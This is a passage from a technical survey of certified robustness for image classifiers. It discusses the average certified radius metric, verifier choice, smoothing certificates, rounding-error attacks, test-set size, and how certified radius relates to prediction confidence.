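| Training | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| MACER | 78.7% | 68.3% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 18.6% | 13.8% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| Full recipe | 76.6% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% | 16.1% |

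The recipe designed to exploit ACR has the highest certified accuracy at every radius above zero, and still would if the table included the other three methods that Sun and colleagues tested. Gaussian training is more accurate only on clean images. With σ fixed at 0.5, it also beat the recipe at radius 0.25, by 57.6% to 54.8%, but someone who cares about that radius would use σ = 0.25, where the recipe is better. Much of the loss of accuracy at small radii therefore appears only when the noise level is too high for that radius.

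Each row of this table combines results from classifiers with different σ. CAT-RS reaches 68.1% at radius 0.25 with σ = 0.25 and 14.2% at radius 2.5 with σ = 1.0, but getting both at once requires a method such as dual smoothing. Choosing the best σ on the test set also slightly inflates every method's results.

### The distribution of p_A

When budgets differ, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of p_A, estimated with a large N such as 100,000. For each value p between 0.5 and 1, the distribution gives the share of test inputs whose p_A is at least p. The true p_A depends on the base classifier and σ, but not on N or α, so anyone can use the distribution to predict certified accuracy under another budget without rerunning the network.

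Suppose we want to certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1.0, using only 100 noisy copies and α = 0.01. This requires a lower bound on p_A of at least Φ(0.5), or about 0.69. With 100 copies, an input needs a p_A of about 0.81 to reach that bound. For the full recipe, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 test images have a p_A of at least 0.81, so we should expect a certified accuracy of about that. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, certified accuracy is 36.5%. The prediction is approximate because the vote count varies from one set of noisy copies to the next, so an input close to the threshold may fall on either side.

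Researchers can also convert published radii back to p_A. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 corresponds to a p_A of Φ(1), or about 0.84. Gaussian training has a certified accuracy of 45.7% at that radius, so about 45.7% of test images have a p_A of at least 0.84.

For a fixed σ and a large N, the distribution of p_A contains the same information as the certified accuracy curve but is plotted against p_A instead of the radius. Using this distribution removes the dependence on N and α but not on σ. A p_A of 0.84 gives a radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.25 and 1.0 at σ = 1.0, so comparing distributions across noise levels can be misleading.

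It also inherits the problem that ACR was meant to solve. Sun and colleagues call one classifier better than another only if its share is higher at every p from 0.5 to 1. If the curves cross, neither wins. Suppose A and B from the ten-point example are smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5. Ignoring sampling error, their radii correspond to these shares:

| True-class p_A of at least | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
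|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

B has a much higher ACR, 0.72 to 0.38, but the two distributions of p_A cross, so neither classifier is better throughout. The distributions for real classifiers often cross too. At all three noise levels, Gaussian training is best for p_A between 0.5 and about 0.65. At σ = 0.5, the full recipe is the worst of the seven methods for p_A below 0.75, although it has the highest ACR. Some pairs do have a clear order. For example, CAT-RS is better than SmoothMix at σ = 0.5, and the full recipe is better than CAT-RS at σ = 0.25.

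It is reasonable not to name a winner when the better classifier depends on the attacker, but anyone choosing between A and B still has to decide which radii matter.

### Do the objections apply to Lipschitz networks?

Lipschitz networks need no sampling, so their ACR doesn't depend on N or α, and rankings can't change with the budget.

Small improvements on easy inputs also no longer count far more than equal improvements on hard ones. With L = 1, the radius is the margin divided by √2, so raising the margin of a correct prediction by 0.1 adds about 0.07 to the radius, whether the margin was 0.1 or 2.0.

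The constant classifier is still a problem, and it is even easier to build. A network can ignore its input and give one class a score of 100 and every other class a score of zero. Its margin is 100, and L = 1 is a valid bound, so its certified radius is about 70.7 everywhere. That exceeds the largest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images, about 55.4 with pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 1. On ten equally common classes the network's ACR is 7.07, and raising the score of 100 increases the ACR without limit. As with smoothing, capping the radii prevents this.

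ACR would still increase as a certified radius grew beyond the largest perturbation a realistic attacker could make. It would also stay the same when a wrong prediction improves without becoming correct, for instance when the true-class margin rises from −0.5 to −0.1.

These problems matter less in practice because researchers rarely rank Lipschitz networks by ACR. Brau and colleagues describe accuracy at a fixed radius as the measure used throughout the literature. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 for two networks per dataset, one tuned for accuracy and the other for robustness. *LiST* (2026) also defines its robustness score as certified accuracy at a fixed radius.

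### ACR in papers from 2025 and 2026

Some researchers continued to use ACR after the critique appeared in July 2025. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, from September 2025, describes it as a measure of overall robustness and claims a record of 2.886 on handwritten digits at σ = 1.0. But the certified accuracies it reports are not better at every radius. At radius 1.25, its best version certifies 92.0% of the images, compared with 88.3% for SmoothMix. At radius 0.25, no version certifies more than 95.4%, while SmoothMix certifies 99.0%.

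The record also depends on the number of noisy copies used per image. The evaluation used 10,000, which limits any ACR at σ = 1.0 to about 3.2. The reported score is 90% of that maximum, so using 100,000 copies could raise it substantially without any change to the classifier.

Seferis and colleagues, also writing in September 2025, use ACR to study how much certified radius a single classifier loses when it uses fewer samples. The objections to ranking classifiers by ACR mostly don't apply to this use.

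Other recent papers on smoothing use certified accuracy for their main comparisons. The dual smoothing paper of December 2025 reports it at each radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods at six ℓ1 radii from 0.5 to 3.0, and Li (2026) reports certified accuracy at fixed radii along with the median radius. These papers are too few to show whether the critique changed general practice.

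## When are two certified scores comparable?

If one paper reports a certified accuracy of 60% and another reports 65%, the second classifier may be more robust, or its evaluation may have been more favorable. We can attribute the difference to the classifiers only if both evaluations use the same norm, radius, test inputs and type of guarantee, and if their certifiers are about equally good at finding certificates.

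Norm and radius are easy to check, because papers normally state them. Test sets with the same name can contain different inputs. For example, *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of ImageNet with blurred faces, which slightly lowers accuracy. The certifier and the type of guarantee are harder to match, and they can change a score by far more than five points.

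### How the verifier enters the score

In the ten-point example, the certified radii depend on the verifier as well as on classifiers A and B. If an evaluator used a looser verifier for A that could prove only 70% of each radius, A's certified accuracy at radius 0.4 would fall from 60% to 30%. B would then have the higher score, 40%, although A had not changed.

Maleki and Adibi (2026) caution in *Cascading Robustness Verification* that certified accuracy is too low when a loose verifier misses robust inputs, and that a network trained with one kind of bound can score worse under a verifier that uses another.

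The two networks tested classify handwritten digits and have the same design, a single hidden layer of 500 units. LP-NN's training used bounds from linear programming (LP), which replaces each ReLU with linear inequalities. Grad-NN's training used a penalty based on semidefinite programming (SDP), which also constrains products of the units' values. SDP bounds are usually tighter but can take hours per image. The last column shows the share of images on which a PGD attack failed, which is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

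| Network and ℓ∞ radius | LP verifier | SDP verifier | Either verifier | PGD failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-NN, 0.1 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| LP-NN, 0.1 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Grad-NN, 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| LP-NN, 0.25 | 78% | 22% | 78% | 78% |

The LP verifier gives LP-NN a much higher score than Grad-NN at both radii. At 0.1, Grad-NN's true robust accuracy is at least 88% and LP-NN's is at most 88%, so the 40-point gap comes entirely from the verifier. At 0.25, the gap is mostly real, since LP-NN has certificates for 78% of the images and Grad-NN can't be robust on more than 42%. The LP scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these two cases.

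The SDP figures for LP-NN may be a copying error. They match Grad-NN's at all four radii in the study, and the average runtimes also match to a hundredth of a minute. The two conclusions above don't depend on these figures.

Small changes within one verifier can affect the score just as much. A simplified SDP verifier certifies 42% of the images for Grad-NN at radius 0.1. Adding one constraint, that a ReLU's output can't be negative, raises this to 88%. At radius 0.15, the same change raises it from 0% to 84%.

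For example, on one image of an eight, a looser SDP verifier could prove a lower bound of only −0.04 on the score for "8" minus the score for "2", while the full version proved a lower bound of 0.18. The looser version ruled out the other eight digits, but it could not certify the image because a certificate requires ruling out all nine.

As a remedy, Maleki and Adibi run several verifiers from fastest to slowest, passing on only the images that have not yet been certified. Since every verifier is sound, one success is a valid proof. The final score therefore counts every image that at least one verifier can certify, so it is at least as high as the best single verifier's score. On Grad-NN at radius 0.1, the LP verifier leaves 58% of the images for the SDP verifier, which reduces the average time per image from 329 minutes to 191.

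The union can also be much larger than any single verifier's set. For Grad-NN at 0.25, the separate scores of 14% and 22% add up to the combined 36%, so the two verifiers certified none of the same images. Maleki and Adibi explain that the SDP solver often fails to converge on some images. A verifier that is tighter in theory may therefore miss images that a looser one certifies.

The result of their method can depend on how the network was trained, so their description of it as model-agnostic is too strong. A network trained for a third kind of bound, or only against attacks, could be robust on many images that neither verifier can certify.

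### Radii from one class or from two

Smoothed classifiers have a similar problem, because there are several ways to convert votes into a radius. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compare the usual formula, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with Cohen and colleagues' longer version, which also uses the runner-up's share, p_B:

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

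As explained earlier, a perturbation of size t can reduce the winner's share to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ). By the same reasoning, it can raise the runner-up's share to no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + t/σ). Setting these bounds equal and solving for t gives the two-class formula. If only two classes receive votes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the two formulas agree.

Suppose σ = 1 and the winner has 60% of the votes. If the runner-up has the other 40%, both formulas give a radius of 0.25. If the runner-up has only 10% and the rest are spread over other classes, the one-class radius is still 0.25, but the two-class radius is (0.25 + 1.28)/2, or about 0.77.

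No certificate that uses only σ and these two shares can be larger than the two-class radius, because a single base classifier can produce both worst cases at once, with the winner on one side of a flat boundary and the runner-up beyond a second, parallel boundary.

This assumes we know both shares. In practice we have to estimate them, and we don't know in advance which class is the runner-up. The safe method is to divide the failure probability α among all the classes. With α = 0.001 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, each class gets a failure probability of one in a million. If all of 10,000 noisy copies agree, the one-class radius is then about 3.20σ and the two-class radius only 2.99σ. The two-class formula can therefore give a smaller radius when the votes are nearly unanimous, although it helps when they are scattered.

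Delattre and colleagues reduce this loss by dividing α among a few groups of classes, typically three to five. They use an initial 100 copies to form the groups, putting the rare classes together. With four groups, the radius for a unanimous vote is about 3.15σ. They warn that dividing α between only the two leading classes is not valid, because the votes determine which classes lead.

### Comparing certificates over every possible vote

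Cullen and colleagues compare smoothing certificates without a dataset. They observe that the radius is proportional to σ and otherwise depends only on the two leading shares. The shares of the winner, the runner-up and all other classes add up to 1, so every possible vote corresponds to a point in a triangle, or simplex. Computing the radii at each point shows where each certificate is largest. This map is the same for every network and dataset, and changing σ only rescales the radii.

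They compare the one-class formula with an earlier certificate based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They also compare it with their own certificate, which comes from differential privacy, the study of how much a random output can reveal about its input.

The privacy certificate limits how much a perturbation can change any class's share. The new share is at most c times the original plus a constant d, and the original is at most c times the new share plus d. After the perturbation, the winner therefore has at least (p_A − d)/c and the runner-up at most c·p_B + d. With shares of 60% and 10%, c = 1.49 and d = 0.15, both bounds are about 30%, so the vote could be tied. Gaussian noise with σ = 1 satisfies these limits for perturbations up to about 0.71, and no other choice of c and d gives a larger radius.

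Here are the radii at four points of the triangle for σ = 1, ignoring sampling error. The last column adds the two-class formula.

| Two leading shares | One-class | Rényi | Privacy | Two-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 1.28 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| 90%, 2% | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.21 | 1.67 |
| 60%, 10% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 45%, 10% | none | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Among the first three, the one-class formula is best only when two classes share nearly all the votes. The Rényi certificate is best when the top class has a large share of the votes and the rest are scattered. The privacy certificate is best over most of the triangle, in places by more than a factor of two.

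Cullen and colleagues mention the two-class formula but leave it out of their comparison because Cohen and colleagues' experiments used only the one-class form. For the same two shares, the two-class radius is never smaller than the others. The gains Cullen and colleagues report therefore show how much the one-class formula understates the radius, and the older two-class formula would give gains at least as large.

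### What the averages hid

Their other comparison places the votes for real images on the map. Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, which has many similar classes, scatters the votes and shifts images towards the region where the privacy certificate is best. More noise has the same effect. These are their ImageNet results:

| σ | Accuracy | Median radius, one-class | Median radius, privacy | Images where privacy gives the largest radius | Radius above 0.05, one-class | Radius above 0.05, privacy |
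|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64% | 0.77 | 0.35 | 11% | 94% | 96% |
| 1 | 43% | 1.57 | 1.20 | 28% | 89% | 98% |
| 2 | 27% | 1.49 | 1.75 | 49% | 76% | 97% |
| 5 | 9% | 0.00 | 2.07 | 79% | 42% | 91% |

At σ = 1, the privacy certificate gives the largest radius for more than a quarter of the images, but someone comparing only medians would discard it. Taking the largest of the three radii for each image raises the median only from 1.57 to 1.59, so the median doesn't show most of the improvement. Combining the radii this way takes almost no extra computation because all three use the same votes, and it doesn't require a smaller α because all three are valid whenever the confidence bounds on the shares hold.

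The paper's main claim is that the new approach certifies 9% more samples at σ = 1. In the table, the share of images with a radius above 0.05 rises from 89% with the one-class formula to 98% with the new approach, a gain of nine percentage points. The gain over the Rényi certificate, which reaches 97%, is one point.

The increase in certificates is also not a gain in certified accuracy. Only 43% of the predictions are correct, so at least 55% of the images have a certificate for a wrong label. Most of the additional certificates are for images on which no class has a clear majority, where errors are probably more common than usual.

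The medians also include wrong predictions. If errors counted as zero, as in the median certified radius defined earlier, every median for σ = 1 and above would be zero. Without that convention, the classifier with σ = 5 has the highest median under the privacy certificate, even though it is wrong 91% of the time.

### Guarantees of different strength

Two identical scores can also come with different guarantees. Ignoring rounding errors, there are three main types:

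| Guarantee | Example | What the failure probability refers to | False certificates allowed per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | verifiers, Lipschitz networks | nothing | 0 |
| Probabilistic for each input | smoothing with α = 0.001 | the noise drawn for that input | 10 on average |
| Average over inputs | proxy certificates at 5% | the inputs, calibration data and noise | 500 on average |

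The third type includes the one-evaluation test by Zargarbashi and colleagues described earlier, which they call a proxy certificate. *RRISE* gives the same type of guarantee. It trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the smoothed classifier's vote shares from one evaluation of the clean image. It then measures how much the surrogate overestimates the winning share on held-out images, and chooses a correction large enough to cover the overestimate for all but a set fraction of images. This correction is subtracted from the predicted share before the radius is computed.

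The main comparison in *RRISE* allows both the surrogate and ordinary sampling a failure rate of 25%. On four image datasets, the two methods differ by at most 0.84 percentage points in the share of images classified correctly with a positive radius. But the 25% means something different for each method. With sampling, it is the chance of an unlucky draw of noise for a given image, and drawing more noisy copies with a smaller α reduces it. The surrogate gives the same radius for an image every time, so repeating the calculation doesn't correct a radius that is too large.

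The surrogate's guarantee also relies on new images coming from the same distribution as the calibration images, but images that an attacker has altered do not. Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating against the worst perturbation of each clean image.

A weaker guarantee can raise the score. In an ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certifies 70.1% of the images. A version that first tries a test that requires little computation, and samples only if that test fails, approves 72.4%. This version scores higher than the method it approximates because the first test can approve images that sampling would reject. The researchers also list a Lipschitz network with a certified accuracy of 35.0%, but warn that it isn't directly comparable because it has a different architecture and a guarantee for every input.

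A guarantee that holds on average may not hold for a particular group of inputs. The low-compute test alone approves 56.1% of the images. If 5% of all images were false approvals, they would make up about 9% of the approved ones, and they could all belong to the same class. The 5% limit is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can be higher.

### Rounding errors

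Even a deterministic certificate can be false, because the proof usually assumes exact real arithmetic, while computers round. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, exploit cases in which rounding makes the computed radius slightly larger than the true one. Their attack moves an input towards the decision boundary by almost the full computed radius, then tries many neighbouring values that the computer can represent.

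Jin and colleagues found adversarial examples inside the certified radius for more than half of the inputs on random linear classifiers. The rate was up to 23% for a linear classifier of handwritten digits and up to 15% for a neural network. These rates rely on ordinary software to measure the size of the perturbation, which the software can also round down. When the researchers used a strict upper bound on the size, the rates were lower but still above zero.

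Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not always work, because rounding error grows with the number of inputs and operations. Jin and colleagues could still break some certificates after subtracting 0.1 from the radii. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The lower limit of the computed radius is then safe to report.

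A certifier that calculates radii correctly can still issue false certificates if the network rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found this with a formally verified certifier that uses exact fractions throughout, because the networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

For normally trained networks, Murray found these failures only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the radii used to evaluate the networks, from 0.141 to 0.3. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain a difference between the published scores of two such networks. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, failures occurred at radii of up to 0.009, about 6% of the 0.141 used for CIFAR-10.

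The risk is much greater if an attacker supplies the network. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.40 to one million and then subtracting the million gives 0.375.

The altered network's accuracy was 98.33%, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but Murray found that 24 of them had another image within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued. The search was not exhaustive, so the true numbers may be higher.

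Increasing the Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can shift the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and adds a separate allowance D for rounding anywhere within the radius. In simplified form, the network must satisfy

margin > √2 · L · r + D.

The new certifier rejects all the certificates that Murray had shown to be false and takes only milliseconds per image. It lowers certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where using measurements from a higher-precision run of the network recovers most of the loss. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is a separate Python implementation that has no such proof.

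### How many test inputs?

Certified accuracy is a share of a finite test set, so it also has sampling error. If the true share is p and the evaluator draws n inputs at random, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. In percentage points, this is:

| True certified accuracy | 500 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
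|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | ±3.5 | ±2.5 | ±0.8 |
| 50% | ±4.4 | ±3.1 | ±1.0 |
| 70% | ±4.0 | ±2.8 | ±0.9 |

Evaluators often use small test sets because certification is slow. Delattre and colleagues, for instance, use 500 images for ImageNet and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Maleki and Adibi's percentages are all multiples of two, which suggests about 50 images. In that case, a score of 88% has an error of about ±9 points. The 40-point gap between verifiers is far too large to be chance, but a six-point gap would amount to a difference of only three images.

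The error in the difference between two certified accuracies depends on whether both classifiers were tested on the same images. If each scores about 50% on a different set of 500 images, the difference has an error of about ±6.2 points, so a three-point lead is very little evidence that one classifier is more robust.

If both classifiers are tested on the same images, only the images on which they disagree contribute to the standard error of the lead. Suppose the first classifier succeeds on 30 images where the second fails, and the second succeeds on 15 where the first fails. The lead is again three points, but its standard error is √(30 + 15 − 15²/500)/500, or about 1.3 points. The 95% range is 3 ± 2.6 points, which just excludes zero. This calculation requires the results for each image, which can't be reconstructed from two published percentages.

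## Does a large certified radius mean a confident or correct prediction?

An attacker must move an input by at least its certified radius to change the predicted label. A user deciding whether to act on a prediction also wants to know how likely the label is to be right. Within one classifier, correct predictions usually have larger radii than wrong ones, so the radius is some evidence of correctness. The strength of that evidence varies a lot, and a classifier can give stable but wrong labels to most images of a class.

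Research on this question is hard to compare because papers use "confidence" for three different quantities.

### Three quantities called confidence

Confidence most often means the softmax probability of the predicted class. Softmax turns the class scores z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax probability of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Some papers use "confidence" to mean the margin instead. For example, *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the margin as quantifying confidence, and divides it by √2·L to bound the radius. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022), which introduced CAT-RS, uses the word for the share of noisy copies of an input that the base classifier labels correctly. For a correct prediction, this share is p_A, which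 determines the certified radius.

Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant changes the first two quantities but not the radius. Suppose a network with two classes and L = 1 gives an image scores of 2 and 1:

| Scores | Margin | Softmax probability | L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 1 | 0.71 |
| 20 and 10 | 10 | 99.995% | 10 | 0.71 |

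Each input gets the same label from all three networks, so the networks have the same decision boundary. If we use them as base classifiers for smoothing, p_A is also the same, because each noisy copy of an input gets the same label from all three.

The softmax probability also depends on the number of classes. If eight more classes tie with the runner-up at a score of 1, the margin and the radius stay the same, but the softmax probability falls from 73% to 23%.

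Smoothing discards the size of the scores altogether. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a vote with a softmax probability of 51% counts exactly as much as one with 99%. Here are two base classifiers with two classes and σ = 0.5:

| Winning class's softmax probability on noisy copies | Average | p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
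| 51% on 95 copies in 100, 49% on the rest | 51% | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 99% on 60 copies in 100, 1% on the rest | 60% | 0.60 | 0.13 |

The first classifier barely prefers the winning class on any copy, but its radius is more than six times as large.

Even p_A and the radius correspond exactly only under the one-class formula, because the two-class radius also depends on the runner-up's share.

### Radius and softmax score on real images

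Kumar and colleagues plotted each image's softmax score against its certified radius for two of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, both with σ = 0.25. Score and radius correlated very little. Some CIFAR-10 images had high scores and small radii, while many ImageNet images had low scores and large radii.

The scales of the two quantities explain part of the ImageNet result. Softmax scores tend to be lower with 1,000 classes, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, and a score of 30% may still be far above every other class's score. Many images also have the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify, about 0.95, so the radius doesn't distinguish between them. The experiment shows that a large radius doesn't imply a high softmax score, but Kumar and colleagues didn't compare either quantity with the true labels, so we can't tell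 from it which is the better guide to correctness. As a remedy, they propose a certified lower bound on the average softmax score, which is discussed further in a later section.

Jeong and colleagues write that smoothed classifiers guarantee a correspondence between confidence and robustness. Their "confidence" is the vote share used to calculate the radius, so this claim doesn't contradict the earlier conclusion.

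The vote share is useful in training. CAT-RS draws four noisy copies of each training image and counts how many the base classifier gets right. If the count is low, CAT-RS tends to train on only the easiest copies, and if all four are right, it also searches for harder noise. But computing this share requires the true label, which a user doesn't have.

Softmax probability is more closely related to distance from the decision boundary when that distance is measured in the network's internal features, the numbers from which its last layer computes the class scores. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) derives limits for one vision transformer with 768 features. An input at least 5.07 from the nearest boundary must have a softmax probability of at least 90%, and one within 0.42 can have at most 60%. Between those distances the limits are loose, allowing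 anything from 60% to about 95% at a distance of 3. The limits don't carry over to certified radii, which measure changes to the image, because a small change to an image can move its features a long way.

### Finding errors by their robust radius

Researchers test whether a quantity indicates correctness by checking how well it separates a classifier's errors from its correct predictions. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed softmax probability as the baseline for this task, but warned that on its own it is a misleading measure of confidence. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction ranks above a randomly chosen error. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

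In the ten-point example, ranking A's predictions by certified radius gives an AUROC of 1, because both errors have radii of 0.1 and every correct prediction has a radius of at least 0.3. For B the AUROC is 0, because its errors have radii of 1.8, larger than the radius of any correct prediction.

A score can rank predictions well without being accurate as a probability. *ShiftGuard* (2026) examined a ten-class network that labelled 92.4% of images correctly, with an average softmax probability of 98.1% across all of them. The network was overconfident, but its softmax probabilities still separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.923.

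Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, instead rank predictions by robust radius in the ℓ∞ norm. These radii are estimates, not certificates. The main method uses the gradient of the loss to choose a direction for each pixel value, then moves every value by the same amount r. It doubles r until the label changes, then uses bisection to narrow down the smallest r that changes it. As with other attacks, the search can miss a smaller perturbation, so it tends to overestimate the radius.

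A faster method replaces the search with a single division:

estimated radius = (predicted class's lead over a rival) / (rate at which the lead shrinks),

using the rival that gives the smallest result. If the lead is 3 and shrinks by 0.6 when r is 0.001, the estimate is 0.005. (The paper prints the rate with the wrong sign.) Leads don't shrink at a constant rate, so this estimate can be too high or too low.

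Yan and Weng also propose Radius Aware Training (RAT), which trains networks to make the radius more informative. RAT trains on slightly altered copies of the training images, which are made harder to classify if the network labels the original correctly and easier if it doesn't. This is meant to move correct predictions away from the decision boundary and errors towards it.

The table compares softmax with the radius from the search method. The last two columns give the share of correct predictions that a user would have to reject to catch 95% of the errors. CIFAR-100 is a set of small images like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.

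| Data and network | AUROC: softmax, ordinary training | AUROC: softmax, RAT | AUROC: radius, RAT | Rejected: softmax, RAT | Rejected: radius, RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.898 | 0.937 | 0.959 | 34% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 20% | 17% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.867 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 36% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.846 | 0.869 | 0.864 | 45% | 44% |
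| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.847 | 47% | 53% |

On the same RAT-trained network, the radius has a higher AUROC than softmax on CIFAR-10, about the same on CIFAR-100 and a lower one on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the radius also does worse than softmax on an ordinary network, although Yan and Weng write that their method beats every other confidence score on all datasets.

RAT accounts for only a small part of the improvement on CIFAR-10. Ranking the WideResNet's predictions by radius gives an AUROC of 0.926 with ordinary training, 0.955 with standard adversarial training, and 0.959 with RAT. The difference between the last two is within the variation between runs.

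More exact radii hardly improve the ranking. Yan and Weng compared five ways of estimating the radius on CIFAR-10, and all had AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.965, although the fastest processed about 90 times as many images per second as the most accurate. An estimate can therefore rank predictions well even if it is useless as a guarantee. Yan and Weng did not test whether certified radii would rank predictions equally well.

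A second score is most useful for finding errors that have a high softmax probability. Yan and Weng repeated the comparison using only predictions with a softmax probability above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, all the scores became worse at finding errors, but the radius declined the least. They show this only in a plot, without stating the AUROC values.

### Predictions that are stable and wrong

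Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, reach a much less favourable conclusion about a related measure. They make six mild changes to each image: a 2° rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, light blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of the six versions that keep the original label. The consistency score is a finer measure that also reflects how much the softmax probability changes. Both measures rest on the assumption that a stable prediction deserves more trust, though neither is a radius.

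Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, softmax had an average AUROC of 0.876, the margin 0.874, the consistency score 0.819 and label stability 0.700. Among predictions with a softmax probability of at least 90%, label stability scored 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the consistency score reached 0.692 and the margin 0.773. Adding label stability to a model that already used softmax and the margin raised the AUROC by 0.001.

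The algebra behind the Lipschitz radius explains why. If a change to the image moves the vector of class scores by a distance d, the label can flip only if

margin ≤ √2 · d.

The original image already gives the margin, so stability can add information about correctness only if d differs between correct and wrong predictions with similar margins. When Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin, d separated correct predictions from errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

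Their results on OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans in four classes, show how stable errors can be. A ResNet-18 labelled 62.9% of the test scans correctly but kept its label 91.3% of the time when the scans were changed. The rotation left these low-resolution scans unchanged, so only the other five changes could flip a label. Even if every flip had happened on a misclassified scan, the misclassified scans would have kept their wrong labels about 72% of the time under those five changes.

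Part of the cause is that class frequencies differ between the training and test data. Scans showing drusen, small deposits under the retina, make up 8% of the training data but a quarter of the test set. The network recognised 12% of these scans, and its wrong labels for the rest were as stable as its other predictions. Across the retinal networks, adjusting the class scores for the difference in frequencies raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%, but closed only about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy.

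Kalita and Singh produced the same effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The network's accuracy on bird and cat images fell from 77% to 9%, but label stability on these images fell only from 87% to 82%.

Predictions can also be stable and mostly correct when softmax confidence is low. A network whose last layer was trained for only 50 steps classified 79.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and kept its label 90.9% of the time, but its average softmax probability was just 25.5%.

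### Why the two studies differ

The faster estimate in *RAT* divides the margin by the rate at which it shrinks as the image changes. If that rate were the same for every image, the radius would rank predictions exactly as the margin does. The radius can separate correct from wrong predictions better than the margin only if the margins of wrong predictions shrink faster. Kalita and Singh found almost no such difference under mild everyday changes to the image. The difference may be larger under the adversarial changes that Yan and Weng study, and RAT trains the network to widen it. This would explain the gains on CIFAR-10, but neither study measured both kinds of change on the same network. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the radius adds little or nothing to softmax, which is consistent with Kalita and Singh's finding.

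Label stability is also coarse, with only seven possible values. Predictions with a high softmax probability usually keep their label under all six changes, so most of them tie, but a radius can still separate them. This helps explain why Yan and Weng found useful information among high-confidence predictions while Kalita and Singh found almost none in label stability. Coarseness is not the whole explanation, since the finer consistency score also did worse than the margin.

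Kalita and Singh did find that stability helps when something has distorted the softmax scores. On images that PGD had altered by up to 2/255, the consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The softmax score's AUROC was 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attack makes the network very confident in the wrong class. An attacker who knows about the check can make attacked images look more stable than clean ones, but in one such test only 6% of the attacks changed the label.

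### Using a radius as a measure of confidence

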